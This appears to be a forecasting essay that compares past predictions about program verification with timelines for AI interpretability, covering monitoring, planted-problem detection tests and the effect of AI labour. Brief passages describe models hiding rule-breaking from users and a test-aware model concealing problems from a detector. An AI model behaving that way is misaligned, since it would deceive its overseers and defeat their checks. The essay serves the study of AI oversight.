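"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" describes an imaginary proof with 67 lines for each line of the program. That was a good guess, since the seL4 team needed 23 and the agents that verified xv6 wrote 190. But the paper's forecast was wrong, because a proof doesn't need readers if a small, trusted program can check it. Hardly anyone has read seL4's 200,000-line proof, and CompCert's proof held up under six CPU-years of random tests.

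They also attacked the "scaling-up argument" that researchers can verify small algorithms first and then combine those proofs to verify large systems. They replied that large systems are not made of small algorithms. More than half the code in a production system handles user interfaces and error messages. The system's specification is often about as long as the program and may change every day, and changing a single line might invalidate a proof.

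This part of the forecast did much better. The definitions behind xv6's main theorem are more than two-thirds as long as the kernel. Re-verifying seL4 after one change to less than 5% of its code took 17% of the original proof effort. In *A Polemical Overreach?* (Lipton, 2019), one of the three looked back on their paper with mixed feelings and quoted the computer scientist Harry Lewis's remark that formal verification of large software systems was "still a rarity".

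So the paper was right about most software for 40 years, but wrong that no system doing a real-world task could ever be verified, though nobody had a good counterexample for more than 25 years. Leslie Lamport, who answered the paper in a letter to the editor, later wrote that it made excellent observations but reached wrong conclusions, partly because it argued against only the most naive supporters of verification.

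Their argument about readers applies better to interpretability than it did to proof. Isabelle could check proofs in place of human readers, but no comparable tool exists for checking explanations of neural networks. An explanation too long for anyone to read may therefore be as useless as they expected proofs to be.

### Hoare's fifteen years

Tony Hoare made the opposite forecast. In *The Verifying Compiler* (Hoare, 2003), he proposed that researchers around the world build a compiler that proves programs correct before they run. He thought this might take a thousand person-years spread over ten years or more. The following year, in slides also called *The Verifying Compiler* (Hoare, 2004), he wrote that such a challenge "may take fifteen years or more". In *The Verifying Compiler, a Grand Challenge for Computing Research* (Hoare, 2005), he came closer to setting a deadline. He hoped to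 achieve the goal within 50 years of Jim King proposing it in 1969, which left "only" fifteen years.

Hoare had listed what success would look like, so we can score the forecast as of 2020.

| Hoare's test | Result by 2020 |
|---|---|
| Programmers have a verifying compiler as a standard tool | No. Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier came close, but only for drivers |
| Tools have checked millions of lines of open-source code for structural faults | Partly. Infer's forerunner found usable summaries for 60% of the procedures in Linux |
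| Researchers have proved more about critical parts | Yes, for seL4 and CompCert |
| Developers have removed thousands of errors from widely used code | Yes, but mostly with tools that can miss errors |

Hoare also looked forward to a time when commercial software would have an 80% chance of needing no corrections in its first ten years, but that did not happen.

He was right about several causes of progress, including better SAT solvers and tools that find invariants automatically. He also warned that many proofs would fail only because a programmer had left out an obvious condition, a problem that bi-abduction later reduced. His main mistake was expecting one tool to do everything, whereas companies got most of the benefit from separate tools, each with a weaker guarantee than he wanted. He also thought industry was unlikely to scale up verification, but the analysers that covered the most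 code came from Facebook and Google.

The same paper shows how hard it is to judge which problems are ready to be solved. Hoare listed a professional-level Go program as too difficult and automatic translation from Russian to English as a failure of the 1960s. Neural networks could do both before 2020, but his verifying compiler still did not exist.

### Kleppmann's forecast after one year

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He argued that for most systems, a proof had cost developers more than the bugs it would prevent, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. He guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. If AI made proofs vastly cheaper, many more programs would be worth verifying.

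Proofs did come to take much less human effort within a year. The xv6 project took about a twentieth as much per line as seL4, and Google DeepMind's agents wrote their proofs about Signal without human help. He also foresaw that specifications would become the hard part, though he may have underestimated how hard. He expected writing a specification to be vastly quicker than writing a proof by hand. That is probably true, but it is no longer the relevant comparison. For xv6, changing the specifications took longer than any other part of developing the proof.

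We don't yet know whether verification will become mainstream. AI companies, academics and specialist firms produced the large proofs of 2026, and they chose programs that were well suited to proof. Kleppmann expected culture to be the last obstacle, and one year is too short to tell whether he was right.

The three forecasts have different flaws. De Millo and colleagues were wrong to treat a lack of readers as permanent, and Hoare was wrong to expect a single tool to combine a strong guarantee with wide coverage. Kleppmann's forecast has done best so far, but it is the most recent and gives no date for its main claim.

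### How long each technique took

Another way to forecast is to ask how long earlier techniques took to get from the first idea to large-scale use.

| Technique | First idea | Large-scale use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof against a full specification | 1969 | seL4 kernel, 2009 | 40 |
| Abstract interpretation | 1977 | Astrée on the A340, 2003 | 26 |
| Model checking | 1981 | Several hardware companies, by 2003 | at most 22 |
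| Bounded model checking | 1999 | Widespread use, by 2009 | at most 10 |
| SLAM's automatic refinement | 2000 | Windows 7 drivers, 2009 | 9 |
| Andersen's pointer analysis | 1994 | A million lines of C, 2001 | 7 |
| Bi-abduction | 2009 | Infer at Facebook, 2014 | 5 |

The middle value is 10 years, but adding 10 years to the start of interpretability would not give a reliable forecast.

The table leaves out techniques that failed. If there were eight of those, adding them to the table's seven would mean that the typical technique never reached large-scale use. Even where techniques succeeded, some projects fell short. The UCLA Secure Unix team finished only 20% of its proofs, and the Verisoft XT project gave up on verifying Hyper-V.

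Recent techniques also look faster than they are. An idea from 2009 can be in the table only if it succeeded within 17 years, so one that needs 40 years is still missing. The lag also depends on when we start counting. Infer took 5 years from bi-abduction, but 45 from Hoare's rules for combining proofs.

The longest lags were partly due to a lack of demand. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary published alongside a paper on CompCert, says that for 40 years most computer scientists dismissed program proof as unrealistic, and that the main reason may have been economic. In the 1980s and 1990s, companies cared more about releasing software quickly than about making it correct. AI companies already want to know what their models are doing, so a lack of demand may delay interpretability less.

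But computing power grew much faster than the programs that verification had to check, an advantage that interpretability lacks. *Verified Software The Next Steps*, a set of slides from the University of Texas at Austin, estimates that large programs had grown 64-fold since 1968 while computers had become more than 4 million times as powerful. The power available per line of code had therefore grown about 65,000-fold. A method that was far too slow in 1968 could become practical without being improved. AI developers use much of their extra computing power to train larger models, so the computation available to analyse each parameter doesn't grow in the same way.

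### A formula for catching up

Analysis catches up with the largest systems only if it grows faster than they do. Suppose that the frontier now has size F and grows at a rate f, while the largest system people can analyse has size A and grows at a rate a. After t years the sizes are F × e^(ft) and A × e^(at). Setting them equal and solving for t gives

t = ln(F / A) / (a − f).

The annual growth rate is 0.693 divided by the doubling time in years. If the frontier is 100 times as large as what analysis can handle and doubles every two years, while analysis doubles every year, analysis catches up after t = 4.61 / (0.693 − 0.347), or about 13 years.

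If a equals f, the frontier stays 100 times as large, and if a is smaller than f, the gap grows. In either case analysis never catches up, even if it improves quickly.

If AI agents double the growth rates of both analysis and the frontier, the 13 years become 6.7. But if the frontier is already growing faster than analysis, doubling both rates makes the gap widen twice as fast. To close the gap then, agents have to speed up analysis more than the development of new models.

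### Software: already there, or centuries away

According to the Texas slides, the IBM operating system OS/360 had the equivalent of about 1 million lines of C, and Windows XP had about 64 million. That is growth of 13% a year between 1968 and XP's release in 2001, or f = 0.126. Spacecraft software grew faster, at 33% a year, from an estimated equivalent of 30 lines of C on Mariner 6 in 1969 to about a million on a lunar lander in 2006, according to the same slides.

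Static analysis has already caught up in the amount of code it can handle. By 2019 Facebook was analysing over 100 million lines at a time, more than Windows XP contains.

For proofs against a full specification, the result is completely different. From KIT's 320 instructions at the end of the 1980s to seL4's 8,700 lines in 2009, verified kernels grew at a rate of about 0.165. With Windows XP as the frontier,

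t = ln(64,000,000 / 8,700) / (0.165 − 0.126) ≈ 230 years.

That number is too unreliable to believe because it depends on a small difference between two uncertain rates. There is no catch-up if we instead use the growth of spacecraft software, or the years after 2009, when the seL4 team kept the kernel at about 10,000 lines and worked on stronger guarantees.

The formula can also be too optimistic, as Astrée shows. The programs it analyzed grew from 132,000 lines in 2003 to about a million by 2007, a rate of about 0.51. In 2007, the formula would have predicted that Astrée could analyze a program the size of Windows by around 2018. But the growth came from one very regular family of programs, and other kinds proved much harder to analyze.

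AI agents make the 230-year figure obsolete, but we don't yet know what should replace it. xv6 is only one data point, so it gives no growth rate. If the largest kernel that agents can verify doubles every year from 6,657 lines, in about 16 years they would catch up with a program that has 64 million lines today and grows 13% a year. If it doubles every six months, they would need about 7 years. But agents also write code, so programs may now grow faster than 13% a year.

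### Interpretability: two months, decades or never

Interpretability also has no gap left to close when measured by the size of the systems it has reached. Researchers now run interpretability methods on models with trillions of parameters, and companies use these methods on new models before release. F and A are about equal, so t is zero.

For the share explained, the first problem is to say what the share is today. Three published figures differ enormously:

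- *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.
- Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, gives more than 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet, and thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. That makes the share about 3% at most.
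- Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job.

These figures measure different things. Cammarata's is about whether we can say what single parts do, while Hilton's is about how much of the whole computation people understand. Amodei's total of a billion is a guess, and many of the features found were almost never active. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch.

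The table shows the formula's result for each figure if the amount to explain doubles every year. That rate is an assumption, since developers seldom publish their models' sizes.

| Share explained now | Explained amount doubles every 6 months | Every 9 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (Hilton's upper limit) | 13 years | 40 years | never |
| 3% (from Amodei's figures) | 5 years | 15 years | never |
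| 90% (from Cammarata's figure) | 2 months | 5 or 6 months | never |

Anyone can get almost any date from this table by choosing a definition of "explained" and a rate of growth, and we have no good measurement of either. Any such date also depends on the last part of a model being as easy to explain as the first. Experience with programs suggests otherwise, since the Astrée team had to change the analyser repeatedly to remove the last few hundred false alarms.

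A 2024 forecast based on the growth of autoencoders would have been badly wrong. Between October 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic's largest autoencoders grew from about 131,000 features to 34 million. At that rate, they would have reached Amodei's estimate of a billion concepts in about five more months, even if the number of concepts in the model had doubled every year. But in 2025 Amodei still put the number found at just over 30 million. Making autoencoders larger had been easy for a while, but researchers were losing confidence that they needed a longer list of features.

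The measure Bushnaq and Gao prefer is easier to interpret. By that measure, inserting an autoencoder in one layer reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. If the computation used for frontier models grows fourfold a year, frontier models used a tenth as much about 20 months earlier, so we could say that the reconstruction captured the abilities of a model 20 months behind GPT-4. If that lag stayed the same, each new model's latest abilities would always be unexplained. A reconstruction of every layer would presumably be further behind.

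### Three targets

"Solving interpretability" is too vague for anyone to score a forecast of it, so the targets below are more precise. Each must be met on a model that is at the frontier at the time.

**Useful monitoring** means that, for at least a year, a developer runs a tool that reads the model's internal activity during ordinary use. The tool catches real misbehaviour that the developer's other checks missed, and the developer publishes how many cases it caught and how many of its alarms were false. The tool can miss some cases and still qualify, as Infer does. Companies already run such tools, so most of the remaining work is to show that they catch what other checks miss and to publish the numbers.

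To demonstrate **reliable detection of a named class of problem**, researchers first name the class, for example "the model hides from its user that it has broken a rule". Outsiders then plant such problems in copies of the model, using methods unknown to the people who built the detector. The detector has to find at least 95% of them and raise false alarms on no more than 5% of clean copies. It then has to pass again on the developer's next model without a redesign.

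This target is much harder because, as Henry (2026) writes in *Whatever the Odds*, reading a model works better for finding a problem than for ruling one out. Even testing a detector would take a lot of work. To be 95% confident that it finds at least 95% of cases, testers would need to see it catch 59 in a row, because 0.95 to the power 59 is just under 0.05. Showing 99.9% with the same confidence would take about 3,000, and each case may require training another copy of a frontier model. Planted problems may also be easier to find than natural ones, so passing the test would not fully establish that the detector finds natural problems as reliably.

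In **a near-complete account**, researchers replace every layer of the model with parts whose roles they have written down. On text nobody picked for the test, the replacement performs as well as a model trained with 90% of the original's training compute. The account also correctly predicts the effects of changes that outsiders make to the original model.

Even a perfect list of features would not be enough for this. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that a model's features have to pass information through a much shorter list of numbers. Their connections therefore overlap, and the weights can show a strong link between two features that are never active together. Someone who read the weights like a program would find many instructions that do nothing useful or even do harm. Turner and colleagues score each link by how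 strongly it affects the model's output and whether the effect helps. Their work, from August 2026, used a model with one layer, which shows how far researchers still are from reading a frontier model this way.

### Dates with and without AI labour

The table of lags gives a rough starting point. Amodei writes that his company developed some of the basic mathematics for studying language models in 2021, so we can count from there. Useful monitoring most resembles SLAM and Infer, which took 9 and 5 years, so the same lags would put it between 2026 and 2030. Reliable detection resembles Astrée, which ruled out one class of fault after 26 years. That lag would put it in 2047. The closest precedent for a near-complete account is seL4, which took 40 years and would put such an account in 2061.

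AI agents should bring these dates forward, but not by the full factor of twenty seen in the xv6 project. They can only speed up the work they are able to do. If they do a share s of the remaining work k times as fast, the remaining time is multiplied by

1 − s + s/k.

With k = 20, the last two dates become:

| Share of the work that agents speed up | Reliable detection | Near-complete account |
|---|---|---|
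| None | 2047 | 2061 |
| 30% | 2041 | 2051 |
| 70% | 2034 | 2038 |
| 90% | 2030 | 2032 |

The share of the work that agents do affects the forecast far more than how fast they do it. If agents did 70% of the work instantly instead of 20 times as fast, reliable detection would come less than a year earlier, because the other 30% would still take six years.

The share is high for proofs because a checker can reject bad work. It is probably lower for interpretability, since people still have to decide whether an explanation is right. Detection is better suited to agents than a full account is, because they can practise on planted problems with known answers.

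The dates below are this reference's own estimates. If researchers reach a target by 2060, its range should contain the date about two times in three. Each percentage is the chance that they don't reach the target by then. "Without AI labour" means people have ordinary software tools but no agents that design experiments or write explanations.

| Target | With AI labour | Not by 2060 | Without AI labour | Not by 2060 |
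|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful monitoring | 2027–2030 | 5% | 2028–2033 | 5% |
| Reliable detection of one named class | 2030–2042 | 20% | 2038–2056 | 45% |
| Near-complete account | 2034–2055 | 50% | 2050–2060 | 90% |

For monitoring, the two ranges are close together because labour is not the main obstacle. A developer has to run a monitor for a year, confirm the cases it catches and be willing to publish the results. Anthropic, at least, has a strong reason to run a monitor, since Lindsey describes better monitoring as urgent. The main risk to this forecast is that a company uses a monitor successfully but keeps the results secret.

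The range for reliable detection is wide because AI progress could bring it sooner or make it harder. Agents may soon be able to do much more of the research than they can now, in which case reliable detection could arrive before 2030. But models are also becoming more capable, and one that recognises tests might hide a problem from a detector, which could then catch planted problems but miss real ones. The table therefore gives a one-in-five chance of failure even with AI labour.

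My forecast for a near-complete account is the least certain. The seL4 precedent makes success look too likely, because seL4 was a small kernel that its designers built to be verified, and after 40 years nobody had verified the largest programs in the same way. Researchers have also moved away from this goal, at least at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But the amount of labour is about to change more than it did in any of the 40 years before seL4, and Cammarata's results suggest that networks may be tidier than most people thought. I see no good reason to put the chance far above or below one half.

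Readers who think the share explained is already near 90% should move the date in the last row many years earlier, while those who agree with Hilton should move it later or give the event a much higher chance of never happening.

### Amodei's goal and the betting markets

Amodei's 2025 essay contains two forecasts, and people often quote only the first. He set Anthropic the goal that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". He also wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, which means between 2030 and 2035.

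I put Anthropic's chance of reaching the goal by the end of 2027 at less than one in ten. The goal covers "most model problems", which is more than one named class, and in July 2025 Anthropic's best result with agents was finding a planted flaw 42% of the time. Lindsey's update of December 2026 describes monitoring, investigation and predicting the effects of training as problems the team is still working on.

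The bet is more plausible, though more optimistic than the table. Its dates fall in the first half of the range above for reliable detection, but Amodei meant a checkup for many kinds of problem, including lying, seeking power and weaknesses that let users get round a model's safeguards. He knows more than outsiders do about Anthropic's unpublished work, but he also runs the company and was trying to persuade people to join the field. He worried that even this would be too slow, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

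Prediction markets add little. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) resolved at 14%. The problems came from a list that Neel Nanda published in December 2022. In July 2023 the list showed existing work on 12 of the 200, so 14% means that the number had risen to about 28. But a problem counted as solved as soon as the list showed any work on it, even if that work didn't solve it. The list may also have missed relevant research.

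A second market, *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?*, stood at 33%. It runs until 2055 and is about whether researchers generally agree that they understand most of the model's internal computations well enough to predict its behaviour from its parts. A 33% chance would be much more pessimistic than the estimates above, because GPT-2 is far smaller than any current frontier model. But the figure is weak evidence, because very few people had bet on the market, its title refers to a percentage solved while the site displays a probability, and bettors have little reason to lock up even play money for decades to correct a wrong probability.

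The third, *What is the largest annual revenue a single company will get* from mechanistic interpretability in 2028, gives a 64% chance of at least $10 million. This fits the expectation that partial tools will be useful soon. It isn't evidence about whether interpretability will provide reliable detection or a near-complete account, because incomplete tools can sell. Coverity had about 700 customers for a tool that missed faults by design.
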